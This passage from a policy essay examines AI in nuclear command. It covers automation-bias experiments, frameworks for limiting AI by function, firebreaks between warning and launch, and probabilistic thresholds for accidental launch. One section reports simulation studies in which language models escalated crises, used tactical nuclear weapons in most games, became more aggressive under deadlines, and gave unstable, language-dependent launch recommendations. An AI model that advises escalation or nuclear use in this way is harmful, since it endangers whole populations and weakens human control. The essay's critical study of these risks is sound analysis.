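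This is encouraging, although the experiment can't show that training made the difference. Cadets had scored much better during practice and changed their answers less often regardless of who advised them. But they were, sensibly, nearly twice as likely to switch for a well-tested adviser as for an untested one.

Both groups also failed to follow correct advice in about 45 percent of rounds. That figure probably exaggerates their distrust. Kahn and colleagues describe these as rounds in which the algorithm contradicted the respondent, but their 1,592 civilian rounds are close to the total for all easier rounds with AI advice:

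702 people × 5 easier rounds × 4 AI conditions out of 9 = 1,560

The count therefore seems to include people who already agreed with the algorithm and had nothing to change.

Neither experiment reproduces a nuclear warning. The cadets could compare the advice with a picture, but an officer looking at a satellite alert may have nothing to compare it with. Their experiment also could not test errors of omission, in which people do nothing because the machine raised no alarm. Kahn and colleagues cite an earlier review which found that people make more errors from trusting automation when it is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. Officers may therefore find it hardest to reject a warning from a system that is nearly always right.

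### Simulated crises played by language models

If a language model helps prepare the options, its tendencies also matter. In studies from 2024, several models escalated simulated conflicts unpredictably, and some were more aggressive than human experts in a US–China game. Those models are now obsolete, and studies from 2026 have tested later ones.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games, for a total of 329 turns. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could differ from the announced one. Both sides moved at once. To simulate accidents, the game occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more violent one, and the opponent did not know about the replacement.

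This is the King's College London study in which at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games, a figure the AI Frontiers commentary dismissed. No model ever chose a concession. All-out nuclear war occurred only three times. In two of those cases the accident rule had raised GPT-5.2's choice to the maximum, and only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately.

Payne's finding about deadlines is more useful for judging human control. GPT-5.2 seldom used nuclear weapons when it had no deadline and lost all four of its games against other models, but when it had one, it used them in every game and won six of eight. Only some scenarios had deadlines, so Payne cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the scenario. Still, a model that seems restrained in a test without a deadline could give quite different advice when a president has minutes left.

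*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used single questions instead. It gave eight models 151 scenarios written by international relations specialists, varied the country and the wording, and repeated every prompt five times, for about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, models recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2 percent of answers, but some recommended threatening to use them in more than 20 percent.

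The contrast with Payne's 95 percent is smaller than it looks, because he counted games and they counted answers. His games averaged about 31 decisions by the two sides together. If each decision carried an independent 2 percent chance of nuclear use:

1 − 0.98³¹ ≈ 0.47

Nearly half the games would then include it. Much of the remaining gap probably comes from the design of the games, which rewarded winning and let each side react to the other's escalation.

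Jensen and colleagues also found that the models' answers were unstable. All five runs of the same crisis prompt agreed only 43 percent of the time, and in 24 percent of cases a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asked only once would see a confident recommendation and not know that a second run might have reversed it. Consistency does not guarantee restraint, since Gemini gave the most consistent answers and also recommended nuclear use most often.

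Settings that seem irrelevant, such as language, can also change what a model does. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked nine models to advise a nuclear-armed country in a board game against an opponent that could not retaliate. When the country was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 percent of English runs and none of the Japanese runs. Five of the models launched in most runs regardless of language. The launch rates themselves mean little because the game made launching the surest way to win and did not mention civilians. The difference between languages is harder to dismiss because the game was otherwise the same.

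None of this shows what a real commander would do. The models had no families in the target area, no allies to talk to and no fear of dying, and Payne suggests that such fear may have helped restrain human leaders. He calls his scenarios "deliberately artificial". Jensen and colleagues collected no human answers for comparison, and their multiple-choice format had no option to request more information, which a sensible adviser might well do first. No officer received the models' recommendations. An officer might have rejected them, as many people in the aircraft experiments rejected an algorithm's advice. The missing experiment would give experienced officers a model's advice in a simulated nuclear crisis, some of it deliberately wrong, and measure how often they noticed the errors.

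### Five tests for a claim of human control

The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that security agreements must turn the broad principle of human launch authority into operational safeguards. The sources above suggest five requirements for a state that claims human control. They mostly name the requirements without specifying what would prove that a state meets them, so the middle column is an interpretation.

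| Test | What the state should be able to show | Source of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Realistic exercises in which people had long enough to question a warning, and did | Shanahan, who warns that a crisis may leave no time to ask how AI shaped the advice |
| Independent information | A second source that does not share the first one's software or data, and a note of where generative AI contributed | The UN list in SIPRI, which requires sufficient information; Shanahan on disclosure |
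| Training | Practice with advice that is sometimes wrong, and a record of how often people caught it | The 2023 political declaration, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, which asks for training against automation bias |
| Power to refuse | Written authority to reject the output or switch off the system, without punishment for a reasonable mistake | The UN list in SIPRI, which includes judgement and the ability to interrupt |
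| Records | A log of what the software received, selected and left out, and of who approved the result | French and Pakistani positions in SIPRI on clear responsibility and national investigation |

In 1983 Stanislav Petrov had the power to refuse but no independent information. He was right, but a state should not rely on someone judging correctly without such information.

Governments could publish their training rules and the written authority to refuse without revealing much. Timings and logs are more sensitive, because they would expose how a warning system works and where it fails. National inspectors could examine them in secret, but rival governments would probably have to accept the results without checking them.

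## Deciding which nuclear command functions AI may perform

A functional limit permits AI for some nuclear command tasks and bars it from others. It comes before tests of human control, which apply to systems a government has already decided to use. In his Pugwash talk in Hiroshima, Lin said that a spell-checker for emails at Strategic Command would be clearly harmless and that giving ChatGPT the launch codes would be clearly bad. Most real proposals fall between these extremes, and he argues that specialists have to assess them function by function.

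This approach partly avoids the problem with a broad ban, which excludes useful tools along with dangerous ones. But drafters must define where one task ends and the next begins, and the same software is often used for several.

### Seven tasks and what can go wrong

*Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* (McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues, 2023) gives the most detailed account of the dangers. CNA, a research organisation in Virginia, produced the study for the US State Department's arms control bureau. The researchers searched open sources in English, Russian and Mandarin for how the United States, Russia and China use AI in nuclear operations. They then drew up imaginary forces for each country in about 2035, and specialists in AI and nuclear weapons discussed in two one-day workshops how those forces might interact in a crisis or war. The findings are therefore informed conjecture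 about future systems.

CNA counts both unwanted and failed nuclear strikes as dangers. A country that survives a failed strike has a strong reason to disarm the attacker before the attacker tries again. Unreliable AI is therefore a risk in missile guidance as well as in warning centres.

Maintenance looks like the safest function for AI. Software can predict which parts will fail, and a wrong prediction usually does little harm. Base security is riskier, since a faulty biometric lock might keep out an authorised crew or let in an intruder.

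In communications, AI can choose the best route for a message or detect hackers. The danger is greater when it also decides whose orders are valid. The CNA team imagined one program that passes launch authority to the most senior survivor still in contact with the forces, and another that sends launch orders automatically. A mistake by the first could lead to an unauthorised launch before anyone had time to stop it.

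Intelligence analysts and early warning officers both interpret what an enemy is doing, but analysts may have days to do it, while warning officers may have only minutes. An analysis program might treat a routine change in troop or missile movements as significant and pass the error on to other software. A warning program might report a probable attack when a technical fault has cut off its contact with several sensors.

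Strike planning, which covers the choice of targets, weapons and routes, happens mostly in peacetime, while decision support software proposes responses to leaders during a crisis. McDonnell and colleagues point out that most training data come from peacetime, when a massive cyberattack might look like grounds for nuclear retaliation. But in a war that has already killed thousands, an enemy who switches from missiles to cyberattacks may be trying to de-escalate. Software trained without data from such a war could easily recommend the wrong response.

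The last task, authorisation and release, is the one that launch bans address.

The CNA team sorted the dangers into technical failures, human problems such as misplaced trust and fading skills, and leaders' misjudgements of the military balance. It also found that AI could reduce nuclear risk in some areas, including by making weapons safer and giving leaders more time to decide. For maintenance, planning and decision support, it concluded that AI could raise or lower the risk, depending on the details. The researchers compare this with an old attempt by scholars to classify weapons as offensive or defensive. Barbed wire protects a trench, but an attacker can also use it to hold captured ground. Limits based on function face the same objection, because the task alone does not fully determine how dangerous AI would be in it.

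### What the five nuclear powers want from AI

The same State Department bureau supported *AI and nuclear command, control and communications*, which Alice Saltini wrote for the European Leadership Network in 2023. Saltini drew on four national surveys that non-governmental experts wrote for the network, and researched the American material herself. These experts compared their findings at a workshop. At a second workshop, specialists from all five countries, including defence practitioners and people from industry, took part in two tabletop exercises about an adversary that seemed to be using AI in its nuclear command or elsewhere.

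Saltini found that all five states value AI for surveillance, early warning, decision support and secure communications, and that all five reject complete automation of nuclear decisions. She inferred this from open sources, some of which never mention nuclear weapons, and it does not describe an agreement among the five governments. For China and Russia, her inference relies heavily on unofficial writing by scholars and officers.

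The national surveys differ more than this summary suggests:

- Chinese analysts consider AI too immature to support nuclear decisions. China also wants nuclear-armed states to refrain from using AI-enabled systems to strike each other's strategic forces.
- French writing barely discusses AI in nuclear forces, partly because any such debate might seem to question deterrence. French concern is mostly about other countries relying on AI too much, and French plans include operating without it in extreme situations.
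- Some Russian analysts want AI throughout the command structure instead of in separate tasks. Russian experts also mention semi-automatic transmission of launch orders.
- British experts write about software that predicts an enemy's actions and suggests responses in real time, although official documents do not explicitly link AI with nuclear weapons.
- American sources want faster warning and faster orders, and also a better ability to find and destroy an enemy's nuclear forces.

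Each government would therefore probably want different exemptions from a functional limit. Britain depends on submarines and particularly wants reliable links to them, while Russia worries whether its command system would still work after an attack. The Russian analysts who want AI everywhere would object to the whole method because it relies on separating tasks.

In the exercises, many participants preferred traditional systems to AI for early warning and data analysis. They tended to trust AI advice when it matched what they already believed, and younger participants seemed more willing to trust it in general. These are impressions from two exercises, but they suggest that leaders might ignore a cautious recommendation and accept an aggressive one from the same software.

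### Sorting tasks by risk

Saltini proposes judging each use of AI by the technology and by where it is used. The technological criteria are how well people can understand a model, how broad its abilities are, how well it performs, how it improves with more data and computing power, and how reliable it is. Reliability depends on whether the model states falsehoods confidently, whether it has weaknesses hackers can exploit, and how well people can steer it. In this scheme, better performance can bring added risk, because the most capable models are also broad and hard to understand.

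For the other side, she ranks the areas of nuclear command by the harm a failure could do:

- low impact: monitoring the health of systems, choosing communication routes, training;
- moderate impact: analysing sensor data, cyber defence, logistics;
- high impact: suggesting actions in a crisis, identifying preparations for a launch, identifying targets;
- very high impact: autonomous retaliation.

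She also considers how much the software does without a person, from automating one task to full autonomy. The framework does not yet turn these judgements into a score. It also puts decision support among the high-impact uses, so any limit based on the framework would require all five states to give up something they want.

Saltini mainly recommends a moratorium on high-risk models, especially large language models. The study first applies it to the riskiest areas of nuclear command, but then describes keeping these models out of NC3 systems in general. The broader version would prevent a government from using a language model even to help with maintenance records, which the narrower version might allow.

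The condition for ending the moratorium is also unclear, because the full study and the network's summary of it differ. The full study would keep the moratorium until the models are "entirely interpretable" and engineers have solved their technological risks. The summary would end it once states agree on a comprehensive framework for assessing risk. States might agree on a framework within a few years, but nobody knows when, or whether, engineers will be able to explain everything a large neural network does. In a 2025 brief, the network returned to the question of where to set the threshold.

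Lin offers a simpler checklist of six conditions that make AI safer to use in a nuclear setting. He divides command into five functions. Force management covers day-to-day control and safety of the weapons, situation monitoring tracks what adversaries are doing, and planning prepares possible operations. Decision-making covers the assessment and consultation before nuclear use, and force direction carries out the decision, including authenticating and sending the order. Lin calls his answers a "strawman", a draft for others to criticise.

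| Condition | Force management | Situation monitoring | Planning | Decision-making | Force direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The stakes are relatively low | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Businesses use AI for something similar | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, with reservations | Yes |
| A person has time to review the output | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| People can check the output against facts | Yes | Usually | Sometimes | No | Yes |
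| Staff can separate the AI from the rest of the system | Yes | Depends | Sometimes | No | No |
| Something can limit the worst effects of a failure | Yes | Depends | Yes | No | No |
| Lin's total | 6 | about 4 | 5 | 1 | 2 |

The totals make sense if "sometimes" and "depends" each count for half. But adding them up gives every condition the same weight, and situation monitoring scores well even though a mistake there could help start a nuclear war. Lin says the checklist should start a discussion rather than end one.

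The condition about facts is especially useful for drafting rules. A rule could let software report whether a missile has left its silo, a question of fact that investigators can in principle settle later. It could leave people to judge whether an enemy intends to attack, which is much harder to check, even afterwards. Under the condition about separation, staff must be able to turn off the AI and keep working, so they must maintain and practise the older method.

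Lin thinks a verifiable agreement on AI in nuclear command is unlikely, partly because Russian and Western specialists mean different things by "AI". But a state can apply the checklist to its own systems without waiting for an agreement.

### Breaking the links between tasks

A state could also control how a permitted function connects to the next. The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human “In the Loop”* (2024), by Michael Klare and Xiaodon Liang, proposes separating early-warning systems from the systems that authorise nuclear use, so that a person would have to carry results from one to the other. Klare and Liang call this separation a firebreak.

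They also recommend that when the United States replaces its ageing command systems, the new systems perform the same tasks and keep every level of human oversight. Engineers could improve security and reliability but would not add unnecessary functions. This is easier to apply than a general call for caution, because officials could list each point at which a person now checks something and ask whether the new system keeps that check.

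Daryl Kimball went further in his July 2026 remarks to the Nobel laureates' assembly, which the Arms Control Association published. He wants warning algorithms to be physically disconnected from launch authority, as the 2025 Normandy briefing also recommended. He would also bar AI-assisted software from selecting targets for nuclear war plans and from choosing new targets once a nuclear war has begun ("adaptive" targeting). He proposes automated "tripwires" in command systems that would block any step towards nuclear use or escalation that a human has not approved.

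An engineer can verify the physical gap fairly easily by checking that no cable joins the two systems. The tripwire is harder to verify because it is automated and has to recognise a dangerous action. It could miss one or block a valid order, and CNA warns about the second of these failures. Planners who must guarantee that an authorised launch succeeds will ask for strong evidence before they accept a tripwire.

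In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Kimball (2026) proposes that nuclear-armed states hold technical talks on such firebreaks. He would also require military officials to report regularly on their use of AI in nuclear operations, and would have independent auditors check that they follow good practice.

The association is developing these ideas with the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab and the European Leadership Network, with funding from the Carnegie Corporation of New York. According to *Firebreaks*, the European Leadership Network's description of the project, the partners will draw up a list of specific measures and test them in tabletop exercises for the United States. They will then ask experts on other nuclear-armed states whether the measures would work there. Starting with the United States is sensible because much more is public about its systems, but a firebreak designed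 for a president with sole authority may not suit a country where a committee decides. The description contains no findings. On 1 November 2026 the Arms Control Association published a feature article with almost the same title as the project, *Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration Into Nuclear Weapons Operations*.

### Agreement and disagreement by function

The comparison below translates three sets of proposals into permissions. For Lin, a total of five or six counts as allowed, about four as conditional, and one or two as barred. For Saltini, "barred for now" refers to the high-risk models covered by her moratorium. CNA is omitted because it assessed effects and did not assign permissions, though most of the rows would be conditional by its reasoning.

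| Function | Saltini | Lin | Arms Control Association |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintenance | Allowed | Allowed | Silent |
| Communications | Allowed for routing, conditional for cyber defence | Silent, except on launch orders | Conditional: better security and reliability, no unnecessary new functions |
| Intelligence analysis | Conditional, but barred for now from identifying launch preparations | Conditional | Silent |
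| Early warning | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional on a break before launch systems |
| Strike planning | Barred for now from identifying targets | Allowed | Barred from selecting nuclear targets |
| Decision support | Barred for now from suggesting actions in a crisis | Barred | Barred from choosing new targets during a nuclear war, otherwise silent |
| Authorisation and release | Barred | Barred | Barred |

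The sharpest disagreement is over strike planning. Lin would allow AI in it, largely because people have time to review a plan made in advance, unlike targets chosen in real time. Kimball would exclude AI from both planning and real-time targeting. Lin seems to underestimate the stakes in planning, which he calls low, since a president may one day have to choose among those plans. But time for review is an advantage if staff use it. A reasonable compromise would let software check human-written plans for problems such as conflicting routes and leave the choice of targets to people.

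### The boundary case of early warning

All three proposals permit AI in early warning under conditions, but the conditions are vague where they need to be precise. Agahi (2026) writes in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that AI could improve how warning systems process, verify and present information. A drafter has to decide which of these steps to permit.

Saltini's categories alone cannot determine which functions AI may perform, because they can overlap. She rates analysing sensor data as moderate-impact and identifying launch preparations as high-impact, but a single program could do both with the same satellite image. She also says that an unreliable image-recognition model would be highly risky in satellite analysis. Klare and Liang think it premature to rely on such algorithms for strategic warning. Software trained on thousands of simulated surprise attacks might learn signs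 that mean nothing in practice, or mistake a conventional strike for the start of a nuclear one. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation adds that the software's false conclusions may look accurate.

Lin's checklist has a similar problem. He gives situation monitoring a "yes" for time to review the output. An analyst who follows submarine movements over several weeks has that time, but an officer with a few minutes to assess a missile alert hardly does. The checklist should split the function and set a stricter rule for the minutes after a possible launch.

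A calculation with invented figures shows why the officer's judgement still matters when the software is good. Suppose a program checks for an attack once a minute, never misses a real one, and wrongly reports an attack in one check out of 100,000. It makes 525,600 checks a year, so it produces about five false alarms. If a real attack comes on average once in 1,000 years, only about one alarm in 5,000 is real. Now take a day in a severe crisis when the chance of an attack is 1 in 100. The program makes 1,440 checks that day, with an expected 0.0144 false alarms, and the chance that an alarm is real becomes:

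0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.0144) ≈ 0.41

The software and its alarm are the same in both cases, but the political situation differs, and the sensors cannot measure it. Lin makes a related point about the training scenario that caused the 1979 false alarm. He argues that AI could not have fixed that problem because recognising a test tape required knowledge from outside the warning system.

A human relay between warning and launch would keep that outside knowledge in the process, but an officer could satisfy the rule by simply retyping whatever appeared on the screen. The officer also may never learn that a sensor gave a conflicting reading if the software filters it out as noise. Participants in the European Leadership Network's exercises wanted separate warning systems that do not all depend on the same AI data, which would help with both problems.

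A workable limit might let AI flag sensor readings and estimate a missile's path. It would bar AI from declaring an attack confirmed, judging the enemy's intent or deleting data before people can see it. Officers would also need at least one source of warning that works with the AI switched off. These limits would slow the process somewhat, and a government that fears a very fast attack may refuse them.

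### When one system serves nuclear and conventional forces

A functional limit depends on officials being able to tell nuclear functions from conventional ones. Shanahan (2026), in *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration*, separates nuclear command and control, the exercise of authority over the forces, from NC3, which he uses to mean the hardware and software that make it possible. He argues that advanced models can affect the two in very different ways. A rule for NC3 could miss a commander who uses a language model on an ordinary office computer to form his view of the enemy.

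The Pentagon is also deliberately connecting conventional and nuclear forces. Its programme for linking conventional command networks, Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, includes integration with NC3 "where appropriate", according to Klare and Liang. Commanders are supposed to receive AI software that analyses battlefield data and offers a choice of responses.

Suppose such software plans a conventional strike early in a war and recommends attacking an enemy command post that also controls nuclear missiles. Military staff would normally look for this kind of danger, but the software may have learned from incomplete data and given the danger too little weight. If partly autonomous weapons then carry out the strike, Klare and Liang fear that nobody will be clearly responsible for noticing. The enemy could believe that an attack on its nuclear forces had begun, even though the attacker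 had obeyed its own limit and kept AI out of every nuclear function.

Lin gives an example from missile defence. In 2008 the US Navy destroyed a satellite with an interceptor from a ship's Aegis defence system. It changed the software and added instruments but did not modify the missile. Lockheed Martin is now integrating AI into Aegis. Lin suggests that China's warning system could mistake an AI-directed launch of the same type of interceptor for an attack on Chinese satellites. He also notes that no political commitment requires a human in the loop for anti-satellite weapons.

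Shared software can also fail inside a country's own forces. Kimball warns that misconfiguring a program intended mainly for conventional operations might lead to accidental nuclear use. Physically separating warning systems from launch systems would not necessarily prevent this, because the fault could start in the conventional systems.

It seems more practical to apply the limit to any assessment that reaches the people who advise on nuclear use than to every system that supports nuclear forces. The broader limit would cover a large part of a modern military, and governments would almost certainly refuse it. Under the narrower one, an assessment would have to meet the nuclear standard whichever system produced it. Officials would then need to trace where the assessment came from, which is difficult once several programs have combined their data.

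McDonnell and colleagues recommend specific safeguards for nuclear operations, help from nuclear agencies in reducing AI risks across the whole US military, and basic research on AI safety with other governments, companies and universities. The second recommendation addresses this problem most directly, because Strategic Command cannot repair a flawed conventional sensor program by itself, even if its own warnings depend on the results.

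The rule also has to reach the people who buy the software. Lin writes that policymakers should manage much of the risk, but that AI is more likely to be introduced through individual programmes. The manager of a conventional planning tool may never read a rule about nuclear command. A contract could require that manager to list every nuclear user of the tool's output and to tell them before an update adds AI or changes how it works.

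## Assessing risk and setting a threshold for it

A functional limit can permit AI for a task without specifying how reliable the system must be. The rules for American nuclear power stations once had a similar gap. Regulators required extensive safety equipment, but until 1975 nobody had a method for estimating the remaining risk. Regulators eventually added numerical goals, and two specialists now want governments to set similar goals for nuclear command.

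### A maximum probability of accidental launch

Three weeks after Biden and Xi endorsed human control of nuclear launch decisions, *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (Saltini and Pan, 2024) proposed that the United States and China build on that pledge. The two countries would first adopt the general goal that AI should not increase the risk of nuclear war, then agree on measurable limits, such as a probability of accidental launch below 1 in 10 million per year.

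Such a rule sets a result and lets each state decide how to reach it. Saltini and Pan borrow an example from reactor regulators, in which a rule for skydivers could require the parachute to open above 5,000 feet without specifying a ripcord or an automatic device. They think this approach suits AI because states will use AI in different ways and because new kinds of failure will appear faster than negotiators can ban them. Under this approach, a human in the loop is one of several safeguards, each of which can fail. They also say that excluding certain types of advanced AI creates a false sense of security, which seems to be an argument against the moratorium Saltini had proposed a year earlier for the European Leadership Network.

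To show that it complies, a state would draw event trees. Each tree starts with one failure, such as software that falsely reports a missile attack, and branches at every safeguard, such as a backup system that may correct the data or an officer who may check the original source. The state multiplies the chances that each safeguard fails to get the probability of a launch from that starting point. It then adds up the results for all starting points, and if the total exceeds the limit, it must remove a risky use of AI or strengthen a safeguard.

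The general goal and the numerical limit can conflict. Suppose a state's existing system has a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accidental launch each year, and AI would halve it. The change would meet the goal, but the risk would still be 5,000 times the limit. A state that starts at 1 in a billion could use AI that makes an accidental launch ten times more likely and remain well within the limit. A careful agreement would need both tests.

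### Precedents from reactors and warheads

After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission developed safety goals, which it adopted in 1986. One goal is that a reactor should add no more than 0.1 percent to a nearby resident's risk of sudden accidental death. Saltini and Pan cite another figure from 1986, a limit of 1 in a million per year on large releases of radioactive material. According to the commission's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, it had only proposed that figure for its staff to examine. The commission also said that the goals did not replace its regulations and should not be the sole basis for licensing a plant. The precedent therefore supports adding a numerical goal to existing rules. Saltini and Pan largely accept this, since they would keep layers of backup safeguards.

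Reactors also have containment buildings, which may hold the radioactivity even after the fuel melts. In 1980 the commission's advisory committee proposed separate limits for melting fuel and for the release that might follow. It doubted that anyone could show with great confidence that the chance of a meltdown was far below 1 in 10,000 per year, partly because of sabotage and earthquakes. Nobody can recall a missile, so a command system would have to achieve the full 1 in 10 million through safeguards that act before launch.

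Nuclear weapons already have numerical safety limits. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety* limits the chance of an accidental nuclear detonation to 1 in a billion over a warhead's lifetime in normal conditions, and 1 in a million per serious accident, such as a plane crash. Engineers meet these limits with physical parts, including "strong links" that block electricity until they receive a unique signal and "weak links" that fail early in a fire and disable the weapon. Engineers can test these parts in a laboratory by burning and crushing them, but they cannot use such physical tests to assess a president's judgement.

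The Pentagon has also applied the method to launches. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon System Safety Assessments* (1996), part of a manual the department has since replaced, called for an "inadvertent launch analysis" of each weapon system. It defined an inadvertent launch as accidental or unintentional, and an unauthorised one as a deliberate launch before a war order. Neither definition covers a launch ordered by a president in retaliation for an attack that was not happening. Saltini and Pan clearly want to count this case, so a drafter should explicitly include launches ordered because of false information rather than rely on the phrase "accidental launch".

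Neither precedent determines how low the limit should be. Writing for the Federation of American Scientists, the cryptographer Martin Hellman used a criterion from a 1957 Sandia report, which required that expected deaths from an accidental detonation not exceed the number of Americans killed each year by natural disasters. Hellman calculated that this standard would allow an annual risk of full-scale nuclear war of about 1 in 200,000. Saltini and Pan's example is fifty times stricter, but they do not explain how they chose it.

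### An illustrative calculation

The following example is illustrative and describes no real system. A classifier, a program that sorts sensor readings into attacks and harmless events, reviews 10,000 harmless events a year and wrongly reports an attack in 0.1 percent of them:

10,000 × 0.001 = 10 false alarms a year

A second sensor with the same error rate checks each alarm. If its errors are fully independent, the two will rarely be wrong together:

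10 × 0.001 = 0.01 joint false alarms a year, or one a century

Now suppose that 10 percent of the classifier's errors also fool the second sensor, perhaps because engineers trained both systems on the same data:

(10 × 0.1) + (9 × 0.001) ≈ 1 joint false alarm a year

For a false alarm to cause a launch, officers must then accept it and the president must order the launch. In this hypothetical example, officers accept 8 percent of joint false alarms if they are well trained and 18 percent if they are more prone to automation bias. These are roughly the rates at which cadets and civilians, respectively, followed wrong advice in the aircraft experiments. The president orders a launch after 1 in 10,000 accepted alarms, a guess chosen to bring the result close to Saltini and Pan's limit.

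| | Officers accept 8% | Officers accept 18% |
|---|---|---|
| Fully independent sensors | 1 in 12.5 million per year: within the limit | 1 in 5.6 million: over the limit |
| 10% of errors shared | 1 in 125,000: over the limit | 1 in 56,000: over the limit |

When the sensors are independent, automation bias alone moves the system across the threshold. Errors shared between sensors matter far more because they multiply the risk by about 100. To compensate, officers would have to accept no more than one in 1,000 joint false alarms.

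The term for the president's decision is the least certain, because none of the well-known Cold War alarms reached a head of state. If leaders are as unwilling to defer to machines as the AI Frontiers commentary claims, this term would be very small. But if presidents would launch in one of every 100 cases where all their advisers believed the alarm, every figure in the table would be 100 times worse. The table also covers only one kind of failure, while the limit applies to the total across all kinds.

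### Assessing a particular system

In *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems*, a brief for the European Leadership Network, Saltini (2025) uses much the same criteria as in her 2023 study: the model, its role, and the degree of human control and backup. She stresses that these interact. For example, an image-recognition model would be very risky as the only source for early warning, but it could be useful there if engineers had largely solved its errors and security weaknesses and it worked alongside other systems.

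Her "critical threshold" in the brief is that a failure of AI should never have catastrophic consequences. This makes more sense as a design rule than as a maximum probability, because no calculation can show that something will never happen. The rule would be that no AI failure, however unlikely, may be enough to cause a launch. Inspectors could partly check this without estimating probabilities, by assuming that the AI is wrong and asking what would stop the error.

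Saltini advises the European Union to commission research on which uses of AI are most dangerous, set up a task force before the next international summit on military AI, and press to have the subject discussed at Non-Proliferation Treaty meetings. The research could use open sources, but the EU has no nuclear command system of its own to study.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* proposes that two Pentagon policy offices, the military research agency DARPA, STRATCOM and the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the warheads, write the framework together. STRATCOM and the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office would apply it. That office and DARPA would also join the Nuclear Weapons Council, where senior defence and energy officials approve requirements for the arsenal.

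The proposed tests would supply several of the missing numbers. Trials on realistic data, much of it probably classified, would measure how often a model reports false information. Trials with tired, distracted or hurried operators would measure how often people accept that information. Simulated attacks would show how the system and its operators behave when someone tries to deceive them. However, the memo sets no pass mark. It also gives STRATCOM a part in writing the rules, applying them and running the systems, whereas the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does not operate the plants it regulates. An outside reviewer with the right clearances would make the results more credible.

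Participants at the Federation of American Scientists' workshop in February 2025 knew of no American process or metrics for judging proposals to add AI to NC3. The memo addresses that gap. The federation recommended comparing each proposal with alternatives, including simpler technology and changes in doctrine. The calculation above supports this advice, because a president who had firmly decided to wait for nuclear explosions before retaliating would nearly eliminate the final term, whatever software the warning centre used.

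A background paper for the workshop points out that display design also matters. A green box that reads "missile fueling identified" is much less alarming than a flashing red one that reads "missile launch preparation detected". Testers would therefore have to measure the acceptance rate again whenever designers changed the screen.

At a second roundtable in February 2026, attended by more than 60 people, several participants described AI models as "spiky", meaning very good at some tasks and unexpectedly poor at others. Good results in one use may therefore be weak evidence of how a model will perform in another. For this reason, the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) suggests tests designed for each nuclear use, covering false alarms, deliberate manipulation and how well people and software perform together. A tool approved for a supporting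 task would need new tests and authorisation before being used for a more sensitive one. The participants did not have to endorse these options.

In a paper for the same meeting, Austin Long, a nuclear specialist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, judged the risk of an AI false alarm "likely modest" compared with that of today's partly automated system. He may be right, but he gives no figure for either system, and the kind of assessment the federation proposes would need both.

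### Too few accidents to count

Nobody has ever launched a nuclear weapon by accident, which makes the risk hard to estimate. By a standard statistical rule, *n* years without an event give 95 percent confidence only that its annual probability is below about 3 ÷ *n*. Showing from experience alone that the annual risk is below 1 in 10 million would take 30 million years without an accidental launch. The nuclear-armed states together have fewer than 600 years of experience, which would establish an upper limit of about 1 in 200.

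Hellman replies in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* that analysts can learn from near misses. The supersonic airliner Concorde had no fatal crashes before July 2000, when a tyre burst, ruptured a fuel tank and started a fire. But its tyres had failed ten to a hundred times as often as those of slower airliners, and more than 10 percent of those failures had punctured a tank. An analyst who studied these failures could have seen the danger. Records of false alarms and exercises could serve the same purpose in nuclear command.

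Hellman also argues that even crude estimates are useful. He puts the risk that nuclear deterrence will fail at roughly 1 percent per year, which he considers far too high even if his estimate is ten times too high. His figure covers every route to nuclear war, not just accidental launch. He acknowledges that the method is harder to apply to deterrence than to a reactor, because a pump either works or fails, while crises vary continuously in severity and depend heavily on human behaviour.

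This answers only part of the objection. A rough estimate can show that a risk is much too high, but not that it is extremely low. Suppose analysts calculate a probability of 1 in 100 million, but there is a 1 percent chance that they overlooked something and the true figure is 1 in 10,000. That possibility alone adds 1 in a million to the average estimate, ten times the proposed limit. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses average estimates for its goals, so the problem would arise under its own practice.

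Saltini and Pan concede that governments may be unable to quantify the risk with confidence. They think trying would still be worthwhile because it would reveal that promises of human control are inadequate. That conclusion goes a little too far, since a safeguard may work well even if nobody can measure its effect.

The method is more convincing for comparing designs. In the example, shared errors make the system about 100 times more dangerous whether the president would launch once in 100 times or once in a million, because that unknown probability is the same in both calculations. A government could therefore reject a proposed system that was clearly worse than the present one, even if it could not calculate the absolute risk of either.

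### Adversaries and crises

Reactor accidents mostly come from faulty equipment and human error, but nuclear command systems can also be attacked. A hacker who corrupts the data behind two sensors can make them fail together, so a low rate of joint errors in peacetime is weak evidence that the system is safe. A rival has little reason to provoke a launch against itself, but a third party might have a reason to, and a rival trying to blind the sensors might provoke a launch unintentionally.

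Crises have a similar effect without any hacking. Suppose that for 1 percent of the year, or about four days, tension makes joint false alarms, officers' acceptance of them, and a launch order each ten times more likely. The daily risk is then a thousand times higher, so those four days contribute about ten times as much risk as the rest of the year. Multiplying annual averages would miss this added risk.

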